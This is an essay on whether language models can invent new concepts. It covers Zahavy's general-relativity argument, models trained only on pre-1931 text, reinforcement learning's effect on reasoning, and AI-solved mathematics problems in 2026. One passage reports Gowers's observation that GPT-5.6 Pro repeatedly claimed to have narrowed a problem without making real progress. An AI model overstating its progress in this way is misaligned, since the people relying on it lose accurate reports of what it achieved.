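In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models could not invent general relativity. The paper starts from a diagram Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, a scientist jumps from experience to axioms (the basic assumptions of a theory) and then deduces consequences to compare with experience.

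Zahavy analyses these steps using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of inference. Suppose a shop sells apples only in bags of seven:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Someone who buys six bags will have 42 apples.
- Induction works out a rule from cases and results. After watching many sales, an onlooker concludes that every bag holds seven apples.
- Abduction explains a surprising result by proposing a case or a new rule. Someone comes home with 42 apples, so they probably bought six bags.

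According to Zahavy, induction could not have produced general relativity because almost no data contradicted Newton. In Newton's theory, all bodies fall at the same rate if the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on. Newton confirmed that the two masses are equal to one part in a thousand, Laplace to one part in ten million and Eötvös to one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and adding Vulcan would have been easier than changing the geometry of space.

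This is an argument against the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory that discovery is a form of data compression. A defender could say that Einstein was compressing the theories themselves by bringing inertia and gravity into one framework. Zahavy answers that this simplicity was visible only at the end. The draft theory that Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published in 1913 replaced Newton's single equation with ten complicated ones with no clear geometric meaning.

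Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly do the deductive part, deriving general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might avoid some of his mistakes. Grossmann came close to the right equations in 1913 but rejected them because he wrongly concluded that they did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak and static. This mistake delayed the final theory by two years.

Zahavy thinks the missing step is choosing new axioms. Einstein imagined a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through deep space. If the physicist lets go of a coin and a feather, the floor moves up to meet both, so they seem to fall at the same rate. The physicist cannot tell this apart from gravity. Einstein therefore adopted the equivalence principle, which holds that gravity and uniform acceleration have the same effects within a small region.

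Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this principle by imagining physical sensations that no existing theory had expressed in symbols, and that a language model cannot do the same because it has only text. Zahavy proposes training AI systems in simulated physical worlds where they can intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift.

### What Einstein could already read

Einstein's ideas had antecedents, however, and Zahavy's own history of the discovery mentions many of them.

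| Part of general relativity | Antecedent |
|---|---|
| Gravity acts through a field. | Maxwell's equations describe electric and magnetic fields. |
| The laws of physics favour no particular state of motion. | Ernst Mach's work had pointed Einstein in this direction. |
| Time depends on the observer. | Henri Poincaré used the same variable but called it "fictitious time". Einstein interpreted it as real time in 1905. |
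| Energy is a source of gravity. | Einstein had shown that mass and energy are equivalent, and Max von Laue had a mathematical description of how energy and momentum are distributed. |
| Space and time are curved. | Bernhard Riemann had developed a way to measure curvature. |

General relativity therefore resembles multiplication for people who can already repeat a step. The mathematics of the time could express the theory, but finding the right combination and a reason to single it out was still hard. Other physicists could read the same works, and Poincaré had the right variable but did not take it to be time.

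The equivalence principle was also in print by 1911. Einstein thought of it in 1907 while writing a review of relativity, and included it at the end. A model trained on everything written up to 1911 could have learned it from that review. The model would still have to connect gravity with curved geometry, as Einstein did in 1912, but it would not have to make the jump that Zahavy considers most important. A model could therefore pass Hassabis's test without refuting Zahavy's argument. Testing that jump would require training text that ends before 1907.

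The argument from scarce data shows that no human or machine could have found general relativity just by fitting observations. But it counts against language models only if they can do nothing except fit data and deduce consequences, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. Zahavy accepts that a model could notice the conflict between Newton's instantaneous force and Maxwell's fields, and this conflict, not Mercury's orbit, motivated Einstein.

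Zahavy also describes the ARC puzzles, which require inferring a hidden rule from two to five examples, as tests of abduction. By that standard, a language model that solves them can do some abduction. The claim that it cannot make Einstein's jump then depends on the jump requiring physical sensation, and the evidence for that is weak. Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but this does not show that nobody could reach the same idea through words. The thought experiment takes only a few sentences to describe, and Newton's laws are enough to predict how the coin and the feather will move. It is less clear that a system without a body would think of the experiment.

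Zahavy limits the proposal about sensory simulation to the physical sciences. In mathematics, other goals such as generality might guide the choice of axioms, so the argument gives little reason to doubt that a model without senses could invent multiplication.

### GPT-1900 and GPT-1905

Michael Hla has built small models suited to the earlier cutoff. Hla trained GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion parameters, on text from before 1900, then gave it the observations behind quantum theory and relativity to see what it would infer from them. Hla trained GPT-1905, which is the same size, on about 40 billion tokens from digitised books and newspapers. According to its model card, *GPT-1905*, that text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity or the photon.

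GPT-1900's answers are hard to interpret, whether good or bad. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) points out that Hla taught the model to follow instructions using responses that modern language models had written freely. An answer that sounds like modern physics could therefore come partly from those responses. A poor answer would not show much either, because before this tuning the model scored only 23.9% on a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

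### Talkie learns some Python

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that cutoff because works up to the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. Talkie is unsuitable for the relativity test because its training text includes fifteen years of writing about the finished theory. Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on later inventions, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

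So far, they have tested something simpler, which is whether models trained on this text can learn to program in Python from a few examples. They gave each model some Python functions and then up to 100 attempts to write a new one. They ran the same test on modern models with the same architecture, trained on web pages that included code.

The old-text models did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either one-liners, such as a program that adds two inputs, or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

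Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, but a model that copied the example with small random changes might also find a one-character edit in 100 attempts. Knowing how many attempts succeeded would help distinguish these explanations. The result is evidence that a model can extend its training to an unfamiliar notation, but the examples already contained the notation and most of the program.

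### Models with a 1913 cutoff

Luo and colleagues' own model, TypewriterLM, has a cutoff much closer to the one Hassabis proposed. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. A group of economic historians has built Ranke-4B, a family of smaller models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 and 80 billion tokens of training text.

TypewriterLM would be poorly suited to the relativity test. Almost 98% of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and only 0.13% comes from Royal Society papers. All of the text is in English, but Einstein published his early papers in German. A fair test would need a model trained on the scientific journals of the time in several languages, including the papers Einstein and his colleagues were reading.

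### Later knowledge in old text

These models are useful for testing invention only if their training text contains nothing about the discovery, which is hard to ensure. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier version of Talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from misdated documents, or from introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books.

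Luo and colleagues measured how often this happens by asking models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. In the table, an answer counts as strictly correct if it gives the right year and some information not in the question. The looser measure does not require the year. The percentages are for versions of the models trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Before the cutoff, strict | Before the cutoff, loose | After the cutoff, strict | After the cutoff, loose |
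|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The models recall few events from after the cutoff, but they also recall few from before it. A model that can recall only 6% of earlier events will probably miss most of the later ones that slipped into its training text. A stronger model trained on the same text might recall many more of them.

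Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a problem with library dates. For journals and other series, the recorded date may be the year the series began, so volumes from decades later can pass the filter. This is especially worrying for the relativity test because physicists publish in long-running journals, and one misdated volume could explain the whole theory.

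Dating is harder still when books carry no publication date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Alex Liu (2026) trained a model on Classical Chinese texts that were meant to end in 1840. Liu first dated many of the books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, which put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of imperial reigns up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next reign, which began after 1840.

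Liu then used a language model to date the books again and deleted paragraphs that contained certain later names and phrases, which removed most of them. But a search for other signs of later text found at least four whole books that seem to date from after 1840, and an old medical text with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this material, so a model can appear to have a clean cutoff even when its training text includes later writing.

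Later knowledge can also enter after pretraining. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge Talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to its period. An earlier version wrote in "listicles" after this training. In a relativity test, a modern judge that preferred answers closer to the accepted theory could gradually teach the model that theory. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by building their model's example answers from passages in the old texts, using only words from the passage and common words such as "the".

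### Too little old text

Strict filtering further reduces the already limited supply of old text. TypewriterLM went through its collection about 2.6 times during training. The text is also of poor quality because software has to read it from scanned pages. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on raw scanned text was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI systems read the pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

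The models are weak as a result. Luo and colleagues gave the versions without later tuning two sets of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
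| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Unfamiliar language explains part of the gap. On a common-sense test, rewriting the questions in older prose raised TypewriterLM's score from 36.2% to 40.0% and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 66.2% to 54.0%. The modern model, though smaller, was still well ahead. Levine and colleagues found that removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap between Talkie and its modern twin.

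Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They hoped to release a model at the level of the older GPT-3 in summer 2026, but in September Yakura and colleagues still described the 13-billion-parameter Talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Even the original ChatGPT's level is low for the relativity test, since it got most five-digit products wrong and general relativity requires much longer calculations. An earlier cutoff would leave even less text.

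### What a failure or a success would show

If one of these models failed to derive general relativity, it would probably be because it is too weak to do the physics. As with multiplication, researchers would need to compare it with another copy, this one given the equivalence principle and the idea of curved spacetime. If that copy could calculate how far starlight bends and the original could not, Zahavy's claim that choosing the axioms is the bottleneck would have some support, at least for that model.

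A success would be much stronger evidence. If researchers could rule out leaks, it would show that a system trained on human text can reach a major theory that is not in the text. But it would not show that next-token prediction alone was enough if developers had also used reinforcement learning.

The wording of the question would also matter. Asking the model to treat gravity and acceleration as equivalent would give it the central axiom. Even asking for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity would give it a problem that Einstein chose for himself. A stricter test would be to give the model the physics of the time and have it find and resolve the most serious conflict.

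To pass the relativity test, a model should produce equations that correctly predict the bending of starlight and the part of the shift in Mercury's orbit that Newtonian gravity doesn't explain, about 43 seconds of arc per century. A remark that gravity resembles acceleration should not count as deriving general relativity. The model should also choose its own best answer, rather than have researchers pick one from thousands of attempts.

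Developers know that the target is general relativity, so they could prepare a model for it, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing training problems about curved geometry. The Einstein Test proposal would not tell developers the target in advance. The committee could choose a less famous discovery made after the cutoff, which would also be less likely to appear in a stray footnote in the training text.

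## What reinforcement learning adds, and whether AI mathematics contains new concepts

Zahavy's argument that language models cannot choose new axioms is about what a system can learn by fitting data. The language models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 had also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what it learned in pretraining. Mathematicians can also examine the solutions themselves for new ideas, which provides a separate source of evidence.

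### Rewarding results instead of imitation

Suppose people who have never thought of multiplying count the coins in 347 bags of 268 by writing out a long column of additions. A model trained on their text has a higher loss if it predicts repeated doubling than if it predicts the column, even though doubling gives the correct total of 92,996 in far fewer steps. Pretraining therefore favours the methods people already use, which is why Masley doubts that it could lead to new concepts.

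Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker works differently. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. In a common version called GRPO, the weight given to each attempt is

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r over all attempts at that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts find the right number of coins, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the model has too little space to write 346 additions, the correct attempts will be those that found a shorter method. Training then reinforces that method, although nobody ever wrote it down.

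But the model has to produce the method first. If all 16 attempts fail, every r equals μ, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is less of an obstacle in a game like Go, where programs have discovered strategies unknown to human players. When a program plays against itself, one side wins every game, so there is always something to reinforce. Random text almost never contains a correct solution to a hard mathematical problem, so a language model needs pretraining to make its first successes likely enough to occur.

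### What the base model could already do

Researchers test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new by comparing the trained model with its base model on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

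Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On a set of mathematics problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

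An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more reliable, but it has stopped producing the approach that sometimes solved problem B.

A base model could also get a high score at large k by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set, the base model had given valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved. They also found that base models gave high probabilities to solutions written by the trained models, though they tested this on only two problems. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the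 base models.

Distillation, which is next-token prediction on solutions written by a stronger model (the teacher), did raise performance at large k. Unlike reinforcement learning, it expanded what a model could do in this comparison, but only because the teacher already had the missing methods. The result doesn't explain where a method comes from when there is no teacher.

The conclusion about base models also depends on how many attempts count as a fair test. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that if k, the number of attempts, is astronomically large, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. The number of attempts needed quickly becomes impractical as solutions get longer. Suppose a solution has 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If training raises this to 99.9%,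 the model succeeds 37% of the time. Both models can produce every step of the solution, but only the second can solve the problem in a practical number of attempts.

### Learning to combine skills

Some later experiments found abilities that base models did not show even after many attempts. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model first learned a set of artificial functions that transform strings of letters. After reinforcement learning, the model could apply one function to the result of another in combinations it had never encountered, including chains of more than two. This ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

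*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have learned it in pretraining. In one group of puzzles, the machine had to accept any tape that contained a particular sequence of colours. A four-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each of these puzzles.

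Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because it had no successes to reinforce. The researchers therefore first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, even if the program failed others. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose abruptly to almost 100%, much like the delayed jump in the network that learned to add modulo 113.

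This is good evidence that reward can teach a model to solve problems it could not previously solve in any practical number of attempts. It is weaker evidence of a new concept because, although the language was new, the puzzles resemble designing finite automata, which computer science textbooks cover at length.

### A model that invents its own shortcuts

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled pretraining as well. They trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce long strings to a single letter. The model had only 256 tokens for each solution, too few to apply the rules one at a time on the harder problems.

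The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts, which the researchers call macros, that combine several rules. For example, it replaced "bae" directly with "a", skipping the intermediate "bc". These macros were not in the pretraining data. By the end of training, most of the macros in the model's solutions were ones it had found earlier.

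The researchers compared this with a method that keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to predict their tokens. That method improved faster at first but soon stopped improving, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so an attempt could contain an invalid step and still succeed by luck. Imitating that attempt teaches the model the invalid step. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of steps that are more common in failed attempts. This difference may also help explain why next-token training did so badly in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

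Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplify logical circuits. In one of its shortcuts, the model replaced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, which is valid because Y exclusive-or Y is always false. The training neither demonstrated nor required this shortcut, but the model applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits, with different expressions in place of X and Y.

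These macros have much in common with invented concepts. The model found them itself and reused them, and the limit on space made it useful to single them out. However, they are closer to tripling than to multiplication, because they only abbreviate steps the model could already take. Neither task required the model to use one number to determine how many times to repeat a step.

Pretraining still mattered, because models developed macros reliably only if their pretraining text often applied several simplifying rules in a row. Text that used the same rules equally often, but in less connected sequences, did not have the same effect.

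### When knowing the parts is not enough

Other studies found that models fail to combine skills they already have. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of algebra problems in which each answer was needed for the next problem. If its earlier training included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended its ability to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not help, although the model could solve each kind of problem separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on single skills did not reliably help with tasks that combined them, while practice on combined tasks usually helped with both.

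*Select and Improve* notes that its result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. Abdulsalam and colleagues offer a possible explanation, pointing out that Yuan and colleagues started with a large pretrained model. The model may already have learned from its pretraining text how to combine operations in general, so reinforcement learning only had to strengthen that tendency.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the base model can carry out each step of a solution separately and whether it ever produces a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts. If it does both, reinforcement learning makes its successes more frequent. If it can do the steps but never combines them, there may be nothing to reward. In Qu's experiments with three small language models, even models that had mastered every step could fail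 to improve. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to make reinforcement learning effective.

This accounts for most of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested problems that base models could often solve with enough attempts, so there was little room for new abilities to appear. Sun and colleagues chose problems the base model could not solve, then used partial credit to lead it to its first successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher's guidance to lead models to their first successes on problems near the limit of their ability, and the models then improved at both pass@1 and pass@256.

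A model trained on text without multiplication might be in the middle position Qu describes. It could count and add, but might never use one number to control how often it adds another. Partial credit would help only if some intermediate method earned it. In the coin problem, for example, a checker could reward a correct total for ten bags, then fifty, then 347. The people who chose that sequence would have made the discovery easier without showing the model the operation.

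There is less evidence for bigger departures from familiar methods. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, includes some that require a different strategy from the ones a model practised, and reinforcement learning left accuracy on these close to zero in most settings. Sun and colleagues also report persistent failures on problems they call "transformative", the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's term for creativity that changes the space of possible ideas. But their example is a program for a bouncing ball whose starting position makes its motion repeat. Repeating motion is a familiar idea, so the failure is better evidence that the model had learned narrowly than that it could not form a new concept.

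### A toy test of creativity

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether next-token training is a good way to learn to produce original combinations. One of their tasks, Sibling Discovery, uses a made-up family tree in which each parent has many children. Every training example lists two siblings and then their parent. The model must generate new examples with siblings that were not paired in training.

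The Sibling Discovery task imitates a joke such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first to connect spies with shoes. In the task, it is likewise efficient to choose a parent first, then pick two of its children.

Next-token training discourages this method. When the model predicts the parent, both children are already in the text, so it easily learns to find the parent they share and doesn't need to choose one in advance. Without that choice, it has to predict the second child from the first, which is much harder to learn. With ten parents and fifty children each, there are 500 parent-child links to learn, but 24,500 ordered pairs of siblings.

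The researchers scored models by the share of their output that was correct, different from their other output and absent from the training data. They compared ordinary next-token training with a method that also makes the model predict all the tokens of an example at once, without access to the earlier ones. The second method raised the score of a two-billion-parameter model almost fivefold on Sibling Discovery and a similar task. The model trained only on next tokens failed mostly by repeating its training examples.

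Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as an inefficiency and expect the gap to shrink with more data. Their theory also predicts that next-token training would work better if the parent came first in each example. A model with a chain of thought could do this by writing down a parent before choosing the siblings. The researchers did not test chains of thought or reinforcement learning, but they doubt that spelling out possibilities is efficient when there are very many.

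The experiment supports the limited criticism that next-token training can make models slow to learn the plan behind a text, and so more likely to copy. Even a perfect score would not show that a model had formed a new concept, because every new example is another pair of siblings from the same tree.

### Examples and counterexamples

By the summer of 2026, language models had solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including one in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure.

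The problem can be described using a party where every two guests have one of k possible relationships. The question is how many guests there can be before some three must all have the same relationship to one another. With two relationships, friend and stranger, five guests can avoid this if they stand in a circle and each is a friend of the two people next to them and a stranger to the other two. With six guests, it is unavoidable.

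With more relationships, say k of them, a simple method is to divide the guests into two halves, use one relationship for every pair from different halves, and repeat this inside each half with the remaining relationships. This works for 2ᵏ guests. A better method is to divide them into five groups, use two relationships between the groups in the pattern of the circle of five, and repeat this inside each group with the remaining relationships. For eight relationships, the first method allows 256 guests and the second allows 625. Under both methods, the number of guests grows exponentially with k, but OpenAI's model proved that the true limit grows faster than any exponential.

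The mathematician Timothy Gowers had worked on an equivalent problem long before. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), he explains that no such proof can work if, for every relationship, the guests can be sorted into a fixed number c of groups so that no two people in the same group have that relationship. Each guest would then have a list of k group numbers, one for each relationship. Every two guests must have some relationship, so no two could have the same list, and there could be at most cᵏ guests. For the number of guests to grow faster than every exponential, the number of groups needed must therefore grow without limit, even though no three people all have the same relationship with one another.

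Graph theorists have known for decades that such networks exist, and Gowers had been looking in that direction himself. The proof was an important discovery, and he had not necessarily expected to see one in his lifetime. But the problem and the general direction were already familiar, and his account includes no new definition that other mathematicians have adopted.

OpenAI's model also constructed the first non-sofic group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Roughly, a group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether every group is sofic. According to Gowers, people had already proposed several ways to build a non-sofic group, and few experts were confident that every group is sofic. Here too, the model found an object that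 settled a question people had already formulated.

The Jacobian conjecture is a simpler case because anyone can check the answer by algebra. It concerns sets of polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another, such as the rule that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). This rule has an inverse that is also made of polynomials, which turns (u, v) back into (u − v², v). The conjecture was that such an inverse exists whenever the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the polynomials, is a nonzero constant. A language model found polynomials that meet this condition but have no such inverse. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* attributes the discovery to learned intuition combined with extensive computer search. The conjecture supplied the concepts and the test for success, and the difficulty was finding the right polynomials among a vast number of others.

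A counterexample can still contain a new idea. Gowers describes how Efim Gluskin solved a problem about geometric spaces in 1981 by choosing their shapes at random, a method that became influential. A few months is too short a time to tell whether any of the 2026 constructions will have a similar influence, which depends on what other mathematicians can do with them.

### A proof that nobody has read

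On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found in collaboration with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie within 1/2 of the line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions that AI had reduced this bound to 3/8 before the full proof. The title is a joke about people who still call language models stochastic parrots.

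The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof checkers had accepted the proof. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

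It is therefore too early to judge whether the proof contains a new concept. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A proof this long may well contain definitions that nobody has used before, and some of them could turn out to be valuable. Mathematicians could look for the valuable ones with the test from library learning, by checking which definitions shorten the rest of the proof the most.

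If people had to pick out the useful definition, they would share the credit for it, as with the programs that reached multiplication by search. The model would deserve more credit if it had identified the idea as important itself and applied it to other problems.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof could be mathematics' "Move 37". AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game of Go astonished experts and helped the program beat the champion Lee Sedol. The comparison seems fair as far as ability is concerned, but the proof is so far different as evidence of new ideas, because Go players could see what the move achieved once the game was over.

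### What sort of mathematics models are good at

Gowers wrote his assessment in August, before the Riemann proof. He noticed that the most famous problems solved by language models had almost all required an example or a counterexample. He doubted that models were especially good at such problems, since mathematicians need to find examples at almost every stage of proving a theorem. He thought a better explanation was models' broad knowledge of mathematics and their ability to make a huge number of unsuccessful attempts.

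Both strengths help more with some ways of finding examples than with others. A model can quickly test a list of standard objects, or apply the well-known technique of choosing an object at random and proving that it probably works. Gowers thought people might sometimes have an advantage with methods that require judging whether an approach is making progress. For instance, a mathematician may start a proof before choosing the object it is about, then use the difficulties that arise to work out what properties the object needs. He thought people would have this advantage only when there were too many possibilities to search quickly, and that models would probably catch up quite soon.

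Gowers calls the ability to judge progress a "nose". The interestingness measures in AM and FERMAT were crude versions of it. Gowers found this ability lacking in his conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro, which often claimed several times in a row to have reduced a problem to a narrower one, without getting noticeably closer to a solution. He suggests that models might be slow to acquire a nose because published proofs leave out failed attempts, so pretraining provides few examples of abandoning a bad idea. He also suggests that models have less need to be selective because they can search so quickly. He proposes adding a penalty to the reward for exploring too many dead ends.

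Experts' reactions gave Gowers some support. The experts were often amazed by a solution at first, then found on closer inspection that its approach was not especially new and that a suitable specialist could have found it with the right hint. The same would be true of much human work, though. In an earlier post, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers points out that a lot of perfectly good mathematics consists of combining existing knowledge and techniques.

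The Riemann proof weakens one part of this account. The hypothesis is about every zero in an infinite collection, so proving it means establishing a general theorem rather than finding an example. The model's methods are still unclear. A proof of 17 million lines could be the result of enormous search with little selection, or it could contain a few deep ideas that people have yet to extract.

Gowers also described what would convince him that models had overcome this limitation. In 2016, mathematicians solved the cap-set problem with a method that was unlike anything he had considered, far surpassed earlier results and quickly led to other discoveries. A language model's proof would meet his standard if its method was similarly surprising, seemed natural in hindsight and was hard to find by accident. This is close to asking for a new concept, since other people must be able to understand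 and reuse the method. The Riemann proof has not yet met this standard, because mathematicians have not understood its method and so cannot reuse it.

### Choosing the questions

All of these results answered questions that people had posed. Wolfram (2026), in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, argues that posing questions is the central part of mathematics. He values AI for connecting results from millions of papers, far more than any person could read, and for trying out combinations of them with little effort. But he thinks that the questions define great mathematics, and that people choose them using their imagination.

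Current practice supports Wolfram's description, but it is weak evidence about what models can do. Companies gave their models famous open problems because a solution would be easy to recognise and would attract attention. A model that developed a new theory might produce something valuable that no one had asked for, but it would earn no credit for this on the usual tests. AM chose its own questions in the 1970s, though it used rules Lenat had written.

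In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguishes two views of mathematical progress. On the "checklist" view, progress consists of solving problems that people have agreed are important. On the "generative encounter" view, mathematics is open-ended, and its direction depends on human purposes, desires and experience. The Riemann proof is a huge advance according to the checklist view, but according to the generative encounter view, its importance will depend partly on the new questions and concepts that people develop from it.

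In a lecture that McBurnett describes, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on producing proofs first and more on digesting them, until a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Concepts often develop at this stage, when someone notices that many steps are instances of one idea. A language model could do this too. If one turned the 17 million lines into a short proof based on a new definition, that would be much better evidence than the original proof that models can form concepts.

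### Which part of the system deserves the credit

Next-token prediction was only part of what produced these results. Pretraining gave the models their broad knowledge of mathematics, which Gowers and Wolfram both consider a major strength. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at AxiomMath, told Physics World that language models are good at finding similar problems and proofs in past literature. One would expect this of systems trained to predict that literature.

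Reinforcement learning made the models better at using that knowledge over long chains of reasoning. If Yue and colleagues are right, it mostly made existing approaches more reliable, which can be enough for a model to complete a long proof. If the results of Abdulsalam and colleagues extend to large models, reinforcement learning may also have taught the models new reusable shortcuts. Both accounts require a base model that already has suitable pieces of reasoning.

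Search and checking also contributed. A system can make thousands of attempts and keep only the one that works, provided it can recognise success. For the Jacobian conjecture, a calculation was enough to confirm success. For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean could reject any invalid step in a proof too long for a person to check. A checker cannot produce ideas, but by catching mistakes it lets a system explore unlikely ones.

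People contributed too. They chose the problems, and Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof alongside Claude. McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that his part was larger earlier.

To separate these contributions, researchers could give a base model the same problems, number of attempts and proof checker as the model trained with reinforcement learning, and then check whether the base model ever produced the decisive steps. No such comparison appears to have been published for the famous results of 2026. It would be difficult for the Riemann hypothesis in particular, because nobody yet knows which steps of the proof were decisive.
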